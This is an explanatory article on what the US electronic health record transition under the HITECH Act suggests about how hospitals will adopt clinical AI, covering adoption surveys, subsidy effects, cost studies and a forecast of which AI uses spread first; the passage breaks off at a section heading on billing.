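# What the electronic health record transition predicts about deploying AI in clinical care

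## Electronic health records, clinical AI and the argument from one to the other

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which a hospital or clinic keeps patient records, orders, results and notes. Most US hospitals moved from paper to EHRs between 2009 and the mid-2010s. The main push came from the 2009 Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified EHRs and later penalized those that did not. Hospitals are now bringing in clinical artificial intelligence (AI): risk scores, software that drafts notes, and systems that carry out tasks themselves. Physicians, informatics researchers and economists have argued that the move to EHRs shows how the move to clinical AI is likely to go, and that hospitals and regulators can still avoid repeating the mistakes made with EHRs.

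### What an EHR does

Suppose a patient comes to a hospital with pneumonia. A nurse types the patient's temperature and allergies into the EHR. The doctor reads earlier notes and the new blood results on the same screen, then prescribes an antibiotic through computerized order entry, which clinicians use to order drugs, tests and treatments. Before the order reaches the pharmacy, the EHR checks the drug against the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines and shows a warning if they conflict. The warning is an example of decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. After the patient goes home, billing staff use the notes and orders to work out what to charge the insurer.

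A full EHR also exchanges records with other hospitals' systems, which is called interoperability. Few hospitals had close to all of these functions before 2009. *Use of Electronic Health Records in U.S. Hospitals*, a survey of the American Hospital Association's members, found that 1.5% of hospitals had a comprehensive system running in every clinical unit. Another 7.6% had a basic system in at least one unit, and 17% of all hospitals had order entry for medications.

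### From the 2004 executive order to the Cures Act

Much of the early case for EHRs was that they would reduce medical errors. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine estimated that such errors killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year and recommended EHRs as a remedy, according to a history of health software by the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank.

On April 27, 2004, President George W. Bush called for widespread use of interoperable EHRs within ten years. The same day he issued an executive order, printed in full in the White House's *Incentives for the Use of Health Information Technology* (2004), that created a national coordinator for health information technology. The coordinator's office, long known as ONC and since 2024 as ASTP/ONC, still runs EHR certification. The order required the coordinator to write a national plan that would "not assume or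 rely upon additional Federal resources or spending". Bush separately asked Congress to double the money for health IT adoption and did not get it.

Over the next four years the office worked on standards and hired a private nonprofit commission, which certified more than 150 products. The Senate passed a health IT bill in 2005 and the House passed a different one in 2006, but they never reconciled the two. By early 2009 hospitals had plenty of certified software available, but most still lacked even a basic system. In *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act* (2009), the Congressional Research Service identified high costs, weak financial incentives and poor interoperability as the main barriers.

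The HITECH Act, part of the economic stimulus law that President Barack Obama signed on February 17, 2009, addressed the financial barrier with payments to qualifying hospitals. From fiscal year 2011, each hospital's payment was based on a sum of $2 million plus $200 for each discharge from the 1,150th to the 23,000th in the year. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, multiplied that sum by a fraction that reflected its share of the hospital's care, with an adjustment for charity care. The hospital received the full amount in its first year, then 75%, 50% and 25% in the next three. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year and a fraction of one half would have collected about $1.9 million in the first year and $4.7 million over all four.

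Penalties began in fiscal 2015. A hospital that still did not qualify lost about a quarter of that year's increase in its Medicare rates, half in 2016 and three-quarters from 2017. The Congressional Budget Office expected the payments and penalties to raise adoption among hospitals to about 70% by 2019, compared with 45% without the law. Adoption reached 83.8% by 2015, up from 9.4% in 2008, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*, though the two figures may not count the same functions.

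Buying an EHR did not earn the money. A hospital had to show "meaningful use", which in practice meant using a list of EHR functions. The first version of the list took effect in September 2010 and had 15 core objectives and 10 optional ones, as *Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records* recounts. The National Academies' *Summary Overview of Meaningful Use Objectives* gives the thresholds:

- More than 30% of patients on medication had to have at least one drug ordered through computerized order entry.
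- Checks for drug interactions and allergies had to stay switched on for the whole reporting period.
- The hospital had to put one decision support rule in place.
- For the exchange of records, the hospital had to run one test of the EHR's capacity.

These thresholds measured whether staff used the functions, so a hospital could meet all of them without knowing whether its alerts had prevented any errors.

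The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which made the payments, raised its requirements in three stages, set out in its *Stages of Promoting Interoperability Programs*. Stage 1, from 2011, covered data capture. Stage 2, from 2014, covered clinical processes and information exchange, and Stage 3, from 2017, focused on health outcomes. For nearly all hospitals, 2015 was the last year in which they could start collecting Medicare payments, so the focus shifted to outcomes only after that deadline had passed.

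The HITECH Act had aimed at interoperable records, but hospitals bought systems that often could not share them. Congress returned to the subject in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care* (Barker, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes the act's measures against information blocking, meaning practices that obstruct the exchange of health data. William Hersh, an informatics professor at Oregon Health & Science University, argues in *The Most Profound Event in My Informatics Career?* that HITECH's rollout was too hurried and glossed over data standards that the Cures Act then had to address.

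### Four kinds of clinical AI

Predictive AI gives a patient or an event a risk score, such as the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It is a form of decision support, and it resembles the alerts of the HITECH years more closely than other kinds of clinical AI do. One example is COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* (Kwong, Nickel and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study by Boussina and colleagues that compared outcomes at two UC San Diego Health emergency departments before they began using COMPOSER and during a five-month implementation period.

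An ambient scribe records a visit and uses generative AI, meaning models that write text, to draft the clinical note. When an orthopedic surgeon sees a patient some weeks after a knee replacement, for example, the software transcribes and interprets their conversation as it happens, and a draft note appears in the EHR for the surgeon to correct and sign. *From patient notes to prognostication*, a review of AI in orthopedics, counts this among the most heavily researched uses of AI within EHRs. By 2023 some health systems had moved past pilots to full deployment of ambient dictation, and *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* judges that deployment moved faster than the evidence supported.

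Other generative AI writes summaries, letters and replies to patients. Baxter and colleagues had a language model draft answers to patients' negative EHR messages. According to *Clinical Information Systems 2025*, a survey of the year's research, the drafts were usable as starting points, but many sounded generic and some suggested that the patient file a complaint.

An AI agent carries out several steps itself, such as placing orders or conducting a visit. An agent handling a hospital discharge might compare the old and new drug lists, order a follow-up blood test and book the appointment. Robeznieks's *In the push for AI in health care, avoid EHR rollout mistakes* reports a concern about systems that act from Jesse Ehrenfeld, an anesthesiologist and former president of the American Medical Association (AMA). He said that if an algorithm is running a patient's ventilator in the operating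 room, he needs to know where the off switch is.

The kinds of clinical AI differ in how easily a clinician can stop an error before it reaches the patient. A clinician can disregard a risk score or edit a drafted note before signing it, but an agent's order may take effect before anyone has read it.

### Six stages of hospital software

EHRs and clinical AI go through the same six stages in a hospital, and most disputes about safety checks are over which stage a check belongs to. The table shows each stage for an allergy alert in an EHR and for a sepsis score.

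| Stage | Allergy alert | Sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A vendor writes the alert and the drug list behind it | Developers train a model on past patients' records |
| Certification | A testing body checks the EHR against published requirements before sale | An outside body checks the score, where any requirement applies |
| Purchase | The hospital signs a contract for the whole EHR | The hospital buys the score, or gets it with its EHR |
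| Configuration and go-live | Staff choose which alerts appear and to whom, then start using the system in care | Staff set the score that triggers an alert and decide who receives it |
| Routine use | Clinicians heed or override the alert | Clinicians act on the score or ignore it, while patients and practice change around it |
| Update | The vendor revises the drug list or the software | The developer retrains or replaces the model |

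Some software skips a stage, as when a hospital builds its own risk score instead of purchasing one. An update can also send a hospital back to the configuration stage, because a new version can undo choices the hospital made at go-live.

The formal check on EHRs was certification, in which authorized bodies reviewed each vendor's product before hospitals installed it. The program also required real-world testing, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* calls evaluation after installation "never effective". The study compares one vendor's product with the versions running in hospitals. Much of the argument about AI begins with this gap between the product as sold and the product as configured.

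### The argument from analogy

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Adoption followed payment. Hospitals took up EHRs in large numbers once federal money depended on it.
2. Gains came late. The savings and improvements in care that advocates had promised were slow to appear, and some have not appeared.
3. Work shifted to clinicians. Doctors and nurses took on data entry that had been lighter, or someone else's job, on paper.
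4. A few vendors gained control. Hospitals came to depend on a small number of suppliers whom they could not easily leave.
5. Safety evidence followed mass use. Researchers learned how EHRs cause harm mostly after hospitals had installed them.
6. Clinical AI shares the features that caused these results.

If all six premises hold, hospitals that adopt AI in the way they adopted EHRs should expect the same five results. Premises 1 to 5 are claims about the past, which surveys and studies can support or undermine. The prediction rests on premise 6, which combines five claims, one for each result. For example, CEPR attributes vendor control to both the payment deadline, which favored the established companies, and the cost of switching systems. AI adoption could involve similar switching costs without a deadline. The analogy may therefore hold for one result and fail for another, so each result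 needs to be assessed separately.

The comparison between EHRs and clinical AI predates the current wave of generative AI. Verghese, Shah and Harrington (2018) drew lessons for AI from the unintended consequences of EHRs in *What This Computer Needs Is a Physician*. The comparison has since become common among clinicians. At a workshop on AI in medicine, Hersh heard participants insist that AI "cannot be as awful as the EHR".

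Rose and Chen, in *Learning from the EHR to Implement AI in Healthcare* (2024), blame the problems of the EHR transition on haste and overpromising. They argue that incentives rewarded fast deployment and that poorly designed interfaces then overloaded clinicians with data entry and alerts. They want developers to promise less, design with clinicians, build for interoperability and keep evaluating tools after deployment. They also credit the transition with producing the digital data on which AI now depends. Ehrenfeld similarly argues that physicians had no consistent say in how vendors designed, developed and deployed EHRs, and he sees AI start-ups involving them as an afterthought.

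In two working papers introduced in CEPR's *The Financialization of Health Care*, the economist Eileen Appelbaum and the Cornell professor Rosemary Batt argue that federal policy pushed hospitals into EHRs without adequate safeguards. They say vendors and investors made billions while hospitals, clinicians and patients bore much of the burden of flawed systems. In the second paper, CEPR's *Healthcare Financialization Through Information Technology*, they extend the criticism to AI and data analytics, which they describe as entering care with no independent process to examine them first. They conclude that regulators should act quickly this time.

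CEPR's version comes closest to asserting all six premises together, but it overstates one. The first paper says that none of the laws gave guidelines for testing or monitoring health IT, yet the HITECH Act set up a certification program that required real-world testing. The weakness was in what happened after installation, which is a narrower and more useful criticism. DHInsights reports that *Rushing Headlong* (December 2025), by Ho, an emergency physician and health IT executive, makes the related argument that billing and compliance took over the EHR and that AI built on top of it may reproduce the same distortions.

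These authors agree about much of the history but disagree about the remedy. Hospitals and vendors can do a lot during configuration and go-live if the problems came from design and haste. But if the problems came from vendors' market power, a hospital acting alone can do much less, and the remedy has to come from outside, through certification or conditions on payment.

Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) wrote *Déjà Vu?* for the people who run hospitals. They attribute widespread adoption of electronic health records to the HITECH era, along with burnout, workarounds and mixed effects on safety and quality. They draw on that history and their own experience implementing both electronic health records and AI to offer five lessons for organizations deploying AI: respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce, and build for the long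 term.

Before drawing those lessons, they identify three differences between the AI era and the years after HITECH: the regulatory and legislative context has changed, the workforce has less capacity to absorb new work, and the pace of change is faster. The regulatory context matters most for the premises about payment and the timing of safety evidence, while workforce capacity matters most for the premise that work shifts to clinicians. The pace of change affects how long hospitals have to learn from one version of a tool before the next one replaces it.

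## Adoption: what payment did for records and what is driving AI

Hospitals bought EHRs within a few years once federal money depended on it. AI has spread widely without a program like HITECH paying hospitals to use it. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. That figure is hard to interpret on its own because, as with EHRs, a hospital can count as an adopter after doing very little.

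### Installed, used by some clinicians, used routinely

Adoption can mean that a hospital has installed the software somewhere, that some clinicians use it, or that most clinicians use it routinely. Adoption rates fall steeply from the first definition to the last.

Most adoption figures for both EHRs and AI come from the American Hospital Association (AHA)'s yearly IT survey. Wolf, Harvell and Jha (2012), in *Hospitals Ineligible For Federal Meaningful-Use Incentives Have Dismally Low Rates Of Adoption*, applied several definitions of EHR adoption to the 2009 responses. Among acute care hospitals, 12% had at least a basic EHR (ten electronic functions in at least one unit), 3% had a comprehensive EHR (24 functions in every clinical unit), and 2.1% reported functions matching the dozen meaningful use objectives that the survey could measure.

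*Adoption of Electronic Health Records Grows Rapidly* (Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, 2013) reports that by 2012, 44% of hospitals had a basic EHR and 42.2% met the Stage 1 criteria, but only 5.1% could meet the broader Stage 2 criteria. Stage 1 comes close to the middle meaning of adoption, since a hospital could pass its order entry test by entering medication orders electronically for just over 30% of patients on medication. Stage 2 also required additional functions, so 5.1% probably understates routine use.

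AI adoption figures vary in the same way. In the 2025 AHA IT survey, 73% of hospitals reported using ambient scribes, but a hospital could report this even if only one clinic used them. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI to document visit notes, charts or billing codes. Deloitte's survey of health systems, cited by HIT Consultant (2026), found about 30% running generative AI at scale in some areas and 2% running it across the whole organization. In interviews by the research firm KLAS, summarized in Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, nearly every organization was piloting or using AI, but few had extended it across departments. These surveys cover different populations, so their percentages can't be subtracted from one another, but together they indicate that installation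 is far ahead of routine use.

Headline numbers can also combine awareness with use. The AMA reports that 81% of physicians were aware of or using AI in their practice in early 2026. That total includes the 72% of all physicians who used at least one application and the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.

The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks about the third meaning directly. Its 2026 questionnaire asks which tools are in "routine use (i.e., not in piloting)", and names sepsis alerts, fall-risk scores and software that flags bleeding on head scans. It also asks about AI agents for the first time. The 2025 results appeared in October 2026, so the 2026 results will probably come out in 2027.

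### What the HITECH payments bought

Julia Adler-Milstein of the University of Michigan and Ashish Jha of Harvard estimated how much of the rise in EHR adoption was due to HITECH. Only short-term acute care hospitals could collect meaningful use payments, so Adler-Milstein and Jha compared them with long-term acute care, rehabilitation and psychiatric hospitals. Their 2017 study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The table gives the average yearly rise in adoption, in percentage points.

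| Hospitals | 2008–10 | 2011–15 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that, without the payments, eligible hospitals would have changed as much as ineligible ones did. Subtracting the ineligible hospitals' change of 3.2 points a year from the eligible hospitals' 11.0 leaves 7.8. The study's estimate is 7.9, and the gap comes from rounding in the published rates.

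From 2011 to 2015, eligible hospitals gained about 71 percentage points in adoption. Their earlier pace would have produced 16 of those points, and the speed-up they shared with ineligible hospitals would have produced another 16. That leaves about 39 points, a little over half, for HITECH. Adding the two 16-point gains to the official 2010 figure of 16% suggests that adoption would have reached roughly 48% in 2015 without the law. The Congressional Budget Office had expected it to reach 45% without the law, but not until 2019.

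The estimate is only as good as the comparison group, and the two groups differed a great deal. Wolf and colleagues' 2009 figures show how much:

| 2009 | Long-term acute care | Rehabilitation | Psychiatric | Short-term acute care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 87% | 82% | 53% | 49% |
| For-profit | 75% | 67% | 37% | 16% |
| Had at least a basic EHR | 6% | 4% | 2% | 12% |

The definition of an EHR also favored acute care. Only 7% of psychiatric hospitals had radiology images on screen, against 83% of acute care hospitals, but psychiatric hospitals have much less use for them. Wolf and colleagues explain that the law left these hospitals out partly because of doubts about their readiness for EHRs, so policymakers already expected the comparison group to adopt them slowly.

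The study may overstate HITECH's effect. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first and then speed up, and eligible hospitals were further along in 2010, so some of the acceleration the study credits to HITECH might have happened without any payment. The study may also understate the effect. Many ineligible hospitals belonged to larger systems, and if those systems bought EHRs for all their hospitals because of HITECH, the law also caused some of the ineligible group's 3.2-point speed-up. If it caused all of it, the law's estimated effect rises from 39 points to 55.

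The authors themselves, as AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals* (2017) reports, acknowledged that many hospitals might have bought EHRs without the law. The timing still counts strongly in HITECH's favor. Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026), in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements*, give the official series for hospitals:

| Year | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
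|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an EHR | 9% | 16% | 44% | 76% | 88% | 98% | 99% |

The curve steepens when the payments begin. The 2008 value of 9% matches the share of hospitals that had a basic or comprehensive EHR that year. That definition is strict, so the curve somewhat overstates the increase in hospital adoption. Office-based physicians, who had their own HITECH payments, adopted EHRs more slowly, from 28% in 2010 to 51% in 2014 and 91% in 2024.

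The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* puts HITECH's payments to acute care hospitals at about $21 billion, or about $4.9 million for each eligible hospital in the study. Much of that went to hospitals that would have bought an EHR anyway. Divided among only the hospitals that adopted because of HITECH, the $21 billion comes to roughly $12.6 million each if the program raised adoption by 39 percentage points and $9 million if it raised adoption by 55. Adler-Milstein said the money might not feel well spent in 2017 but would a decade later.

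HITECH had its strongest effect on for-profit hospitals. Adler-Milstein read this as a sign that a lack of financial incentive had kept hospitals from investing. Her interpretation is a better guide to AI than the adoption curve because it implies that hospitals will adopt AI without a subsidy wherever they expect it to pay for itself.

### How far AI has spread without a subsidy

Predictive AI was already common before the current wave. ONC reports that 66% of hospitals used it within their EHR in 2023 and 71% in 2024. These figures exclude hospitals that answered "don't know" and count older statistical scores as well as machine learning. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) includes the "don't know" answers in the total and separates the two kinds of model. It found that 52% of hospitals had machine learning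 models in the EHR in 2024 and another 16% had only older statistical models.

The growth since then has been in generative AI, as the table shows for all hospitals that answered the survey.

| Share of hospitals using | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI inside the EHR | 68% | 57% |
| Generative AI inside the EHR | 31.5% | 61% |
| Predictive AI, inside or outside the EHR | 76% | 69% |
| Generative AI, inside or outside the EHR | not asked | 77% |

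The apparent fall in predictive AI is probably due to a change in the questionnaire. The 2025 survey asked separately about tools inside and outside the EHR, and some hospitals may have moved their answers from one category to the other. But the table gives no evidence that predictive AI is still growing.

Hospitals' use of generative AI inside the EHR nearly doubled in a year, slightly exceeding their own plans. In 2024, 24.7% of hospitals were not yet using it but planned to start within a year, which would have brought the total to 56%. Richwine and colleagues describe the growth as far above the projection, but they compare the 2024 plans, which covered only tools inside the EHR, with the 77% figure for all generative AI.

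Even by the narrower figure, generative AI adoption rose about 30 points in one year. EHR adoption took two years to rise by a similar amount at the height of the HITECH payments. But the threshold for AI adoption is lower, since a hospital needs only one generative tool to count, while a basic EHR required ten running functions.

The adoption rate for ambient scribes depends heavily on which hospitals are counted. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, used records from Epic, the largest EHR vendor, and found that 1,744 of the 2,784 hospitals on its system (62.6%) had adopted a scribe by June 2025. Those 1,744 hospitals are about 27% of the 6,561 enrolled in Medicare.

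The 27% is too low as a national estimate because it leaves out scribes at hospitals with other EHRs. But if a health system had adopted a scribe or was still installing one, Yang and Graetz counted all its hospitals, so a pilot in one building could add a dozen hospitals to the total. The 73% in the AHA IT survey covers hospitals with any EHR but is self-reported. Probably close to 73% of acute care hospitals have a scribe in use somewhere, but the share where most doctors use one is likely well below that.

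### What takes the place of the subsidy

AI adoption still benefits from the HITECH subsidy, which paid for the electronic notes, orders and results that most hospital AI now reads from or writes to. In 2024, 53% of hospitals with machine learning models in their EHR were using generative AI there, compared with 4.5% of hospitals with no predictive models (Everson et al.). Use also differed by EHR vendor, at 49% of Epic hospitals and 16% of Oracle hospitals. For many hospitals, adding AI means switching on a feature or connecting one more product, which is far less work than replacing paper records.

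Hospitals are also short of staff time. Yang and Graetz measured workload as outpatient visits plus inpatient days per full-time employee. After adjustment for other characteristics, 73% of the busiest quarter of hospitals had adopted a scribe, compared with 62% of the least busy quarter. Adoption was also higher at hospitals with healthier finances, 68% against 58%. Both findings are associations, but they are consistent with hospitals buying scribes when they need the time and can afford the license. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a survey of 120 health systems by the market research firm Eliciting Insights, in which the share using AI rose from 59% to 75% in a year. The firm's chief executive attributed the rise to workforce shortages and financial pressure.

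The financial pressure is clearest in billing. Among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, according to ONC. The share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%, while the share using it to predict inpatients' risks, the main clinical use, stayed at 92%. Part of the billing increase came from large systems that turned on a tool at all their hospitals at once, so it reflects fewer separate decisions than it appears to. By 2025, 45% of all hospitals were also using generative AI to suggest billing codes from the chart. Ambient notes may also raise billing by recording more of each visit.

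There is less evidence that competition between hospitals drives AI adoption. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns executives that competitive pressure is rising, and Everson and colleagues suggest that hospitals partly imitate one another, but neither measured the effect on adoption.

Clinicians are adopting some AI tools on their own, which no doctor could do with a hospital-wide EHR system. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, a study of nurses, notes that general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are freely available to individual clinicians, while hospitals select and manage the tools built into their systems. In the AMA survey, 35% of physicians used AI daily outside work. The share using it at work to summarize research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39% in 2026, faster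 than for any other use. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a November 2026 survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which more than half of physicians said they used AI daily. They were increasingly using it for clinical questions as well as paperwork, although many worried about its accuracy and effect on trainees.

Staff time, billing and personal habit have led hospitals to adopt AI at least as fast as HITECH's $21 billion led them to adopt EHRs. But HITECH's payments came with conditions. Even if the meaningful use thresholds were weak, the government could decide what a hospital had to show before it was paid. A hospital that buys an AI scribe to save its doctors an hour a day doesn't have to meet any such conditions.

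### The gap between hospitals

In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. That 49-point gap was only one point narrower than the year before. Independent hospitals gained six points in 2024, and at that pace they would need about eight years to reach 86%. Use was also lower in rural hospitals than in urban ones (56% against 81%), and lower in critical access hospitals, which are very small and mostly remote, than in other hospitals (50% against 80%).

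The gap in EHR adoption was similar at first, with large urban hospitals ahead of rural and nonteaching ones in 2012. *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs (2013)* found that more than three-quarters of hospitals had received a payment, but that smaller and critical access hospitals took part less often. Hospitals that treat many poor and uninsured patients were more likely to be paid than other hospitals. They qualified mainly through a first-year option that paid for adopting, implementing or upgrading an EHR and did not require proof that they used it.

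The installation gap then closed almost completely. Payments drew most hospitals in, penalties followed, and by 2018, 98% had a certified EHR. The gap in what hospitals could do with their EHRs lasted longer. Apathy, Holmgren and Adler-Milstein reported in 2021 that critical access hospitals had EHRs but struggled to keep up with more advanced functions. Hospitals that HITECH left out also fell further behind, and Adler-Milstein thought in hindsight that the program should have covered them.

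Without payments or penalties, AI adoption varies more closely with hospitals' finances and ownership than EHR adoption did. Richwine and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held equal, the fifth of hospitals with the highest operating margins were about 11 percentage points more likely than the rest to use generative AI in 2025, and system members were 16 points more likely than independents. For-profit hospitals responded most strongly to HITECH but started late with AI. Only 6.5% used generative AI in their EHR in 2024, compared with 41% of nonprofits, though 51% of for-profits planned to within a year. By 2025 they were about as likely as government hospitals to use generative AI, but for-profit users reported about four fewer uses each. This fits Adler-Milstein's view that these hospitals wait for a financial case before buying.

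Generative AI may narrow the gap somewhat. In 2024, hospitals in health systems led independent hospitals by 22 percentage points in adopting generative AI, less than half their lead in predictive AI. In 2025, critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but the difference for generative AI was small and could have been due to chance. An AI scribe needs little structured data from the EHR and no data science team, so a small hospital can buy one more easily than it can run a risk model.

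Federal money could help, but so far it does not resemble HITECH. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the Rural Health Transformation Program, run by CMS, may help rural and critical access hospitals build the capacity to use AI, but they do not report any hospital's AI that the program has paid for. Yang and Graetz suggest that policymakers consider incentives like those for EHRs, so comparable incentives for AI probably do not exist yet.

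### A forecast of the order in which AI uses will enter hospitals

This evidence suggests that the first uses of AI to spread will be those that save staff time or bring in money soon after purchase, and whose errors a person can catch before they reach the patient. Uses that change treatment would come later, and AI agents that act on patients without a clinician's approval would come last. If so, adoption depends less on what the models can do than on who gains from a use and who is responsible for its mistakes.

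The 2025 AHA IT survey gives a starting point, and the 2027 survey can test the forecast.

| Use | Hospitals in 2025 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribes | 73% | 85% or more |
| Billing codes suggested from the chart | 45% | 65% or more |
| Discharge summaries drafted for patients | 34% | 55% or more |
| Treatment recommendations | 41% | 50% or less |
| AI agents that place clinical orders without sign-off | not asked | under 5% |

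Scores that predict inpatients' risks, at 70% in 2025, should stay between 65% and 80%, because most hospitals that want them already have them.

The riskiest part of the forecast is that drafted discharge summaries will overtake treatment recommendations, which were 7 points ahead in 2025. But treatment recommendations barely grew between 2023 and 2024, from 43% to 45% of hospitals with predictive AI. Physicians' expectations also support this prediction. Among those who considered a use relevant to their practice, 65% were using AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes or expected to by the end of 2026, compared with 45% for help with diagnosis. Hospital technology chiefs are also still refusing some uses outright, and *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* (Bruce, 2026) reports their reasons at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems.

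Earlier forecasts in this field were too low. The Congressional Budget Office expected 70% of hospitals to have EHRs by 2019, but 98% had them by 2018. Everson and colleagues expected half of hospitals to use generative AI by the end of 2025, and 61% had it in their EHR when surveyed that year. The percentages in the table could therefore also be too low, so their order is a better test of the reasoning than their levels.

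The predicted order would be wrong if treatment recommendations gained more points than billing codes between the 2025 and 2027 surveys, or if hospitals put agents that place clinical orders into routine use before agents that handle scheduling or insurers' approvals. The forecast covers only what hospitals install, so physicians' use of chatbots for clinical questions would not count against it, but such use does mean that AI can influence treatment before a hospital has approved any tool for that purpose. A federal payment tied to a particular use could also change the order, since HITECH suggests that hospitals would move toward whatever the payment rewarded.

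## Financial returns: promised savings, billing gains and delay

The best-known financial promise about EHRs came in 2005, when researchers at the nonprofit RAND Corporation estimated that the systems could eventually save the United States more than $81 billion a year. Kellermann and Jones (2013), who reassessed the estimate for RAND, credited it with energizing federal policy. Researchers have since had trouble finding those savings, but have found it easier to show that hospitals and doctors gained from better billing. The early returns on clinical AI look similar.

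### RAND's forecast and its reassessment

*Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues, 2005) compared health care with industries that already relied on IT and modeled what EHRs could save. Their research summary, *Health Information Technology* (2005), put the savings from efficiency at $77 billion a year. Better prevention and care of chronic illness could raise the total to the $162 billion a year that the Commonwealth Fund (2005) reported. RAND estimated that EHRs would cost hospitals an average of $6.5 billion a year over 15 years and doctors $1.1 billion, so the eventual yearly savings would be more than ten times the yearly cost.

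Hillestad and colleagues assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices would adopt EHRs, that the systems would exchange records, and that staff would change how they worked. They called their estimates "not predictions of what will happen but of what could happen". Kellermann and Jones later quoted this caveat, but it got less attention than the $81 billion figure. Health Imaging listed Cerner and GE Healthcare, which both sold EHRs, among the study's funders.

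By 2013 national health spending had grown from $2 trillion to $2.8 trillion, and Kellermann and Jones judged that care was only marginally better, "if that". In RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise* (2013), Kellermann described the productivity gains as delayed and blamed slow adoption and providers' failure to change their processes.

The growth in spending does not by itself refute the forecast. Savings of $81 billion would have been about 4% of the 2005 total, and spending grew by ten times that amount, for many reasons. Slow adoption was also a fair explanation for a shortfall in savings in 2012, when most hospitals lacked even a basic EHR. But nearly all had one by 2018, so slow adoption can't explain any shortfall in hospitals' savings since then.

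### What happened to hospitals' costs

Dranove, Greenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied thousands of US hospitals from 1996 to 2009. They used Medicare cost reports and survey data on EHR adoption to measure how the cost of an average admission changed after a hospital adopted. Costs rose slightly on average. They fell after three years at hospitals in places with a lot of IT activity, but elsewhere were still higher six years after adoption.

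Dranove and colleagues favor an explanation based on complementary skills. A hospital that installs computerized order entry also needs people who can connect it to the pharmacy and laboratory systems, repair it, and reorganize the work of nurses and clerks around it. A hospital can hire these people more easily where other local industries already employ them.

The economist Leila Agha reached a similar average result with different data. Her 2014 study of Medicare claims from 1998 to 2005 linked health IT to a 1.3% rise in billed charges, with no sign of savings even five years after adoption. By contrast, *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* reported lower costs at hospitals with advanced EHRs. That association could mean that the EHRs saved money, or that better-run hospitals bought advanced systems first.

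The data in Agha's and Dranove's studies end before the HITECH payments began, so they describe hospitals that bought EHRs without a subsidy. HITECH then led many small and rural hospitals to adopt EHRs. These hospitals probably had less access to IT skills, so their returns may well have been worse.

### Delay or failure

Economists call a dip followed by a gain the productivity J-curve, a term from Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Adopting a major new technology requires spending on training, new procedures and reorganized jobs. That spending counts as a cost immediately, but the know-how it builds doesn't show up in the accounts until it starts to save money. The table shows an example for an invented hospital, in millions of dollars.

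| Year | Extra spending | Savings | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | −7 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | −3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | +1 |

An evaluation at the end of year 2 would find the hospital $9 million down, and a project that was never going to work could look nearly the same then.

Telling a delay from a failure requires stating in advance what should improve and by when, then comparing the hospital with others that do not yet have the software. Kellermann's explanation in 2013 named no date, so no result could have contradicted it. Dranove and colleagues come closer to a test. If savings were only a matter of time, costs should have started to fall everywhere, though later in some places. After six years they had not fallen outside the IT-intensive places, which suggests that waiting is not enough without the skills.

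Those skills may have spread since, as NBER's *Does Health Information Technology Reduce Costs?* predicted, and costs elsewhere may have fallen after 2009. This is hard to check now because nearly every hospital has an EHR, which leaves no comparison group. AI rollouts still have one, because hospitals often switch on a tool for some doctors before others. A hospital that records costs for both groups can find out whether the tool is saving money.

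### The dispute over EHRs and billing

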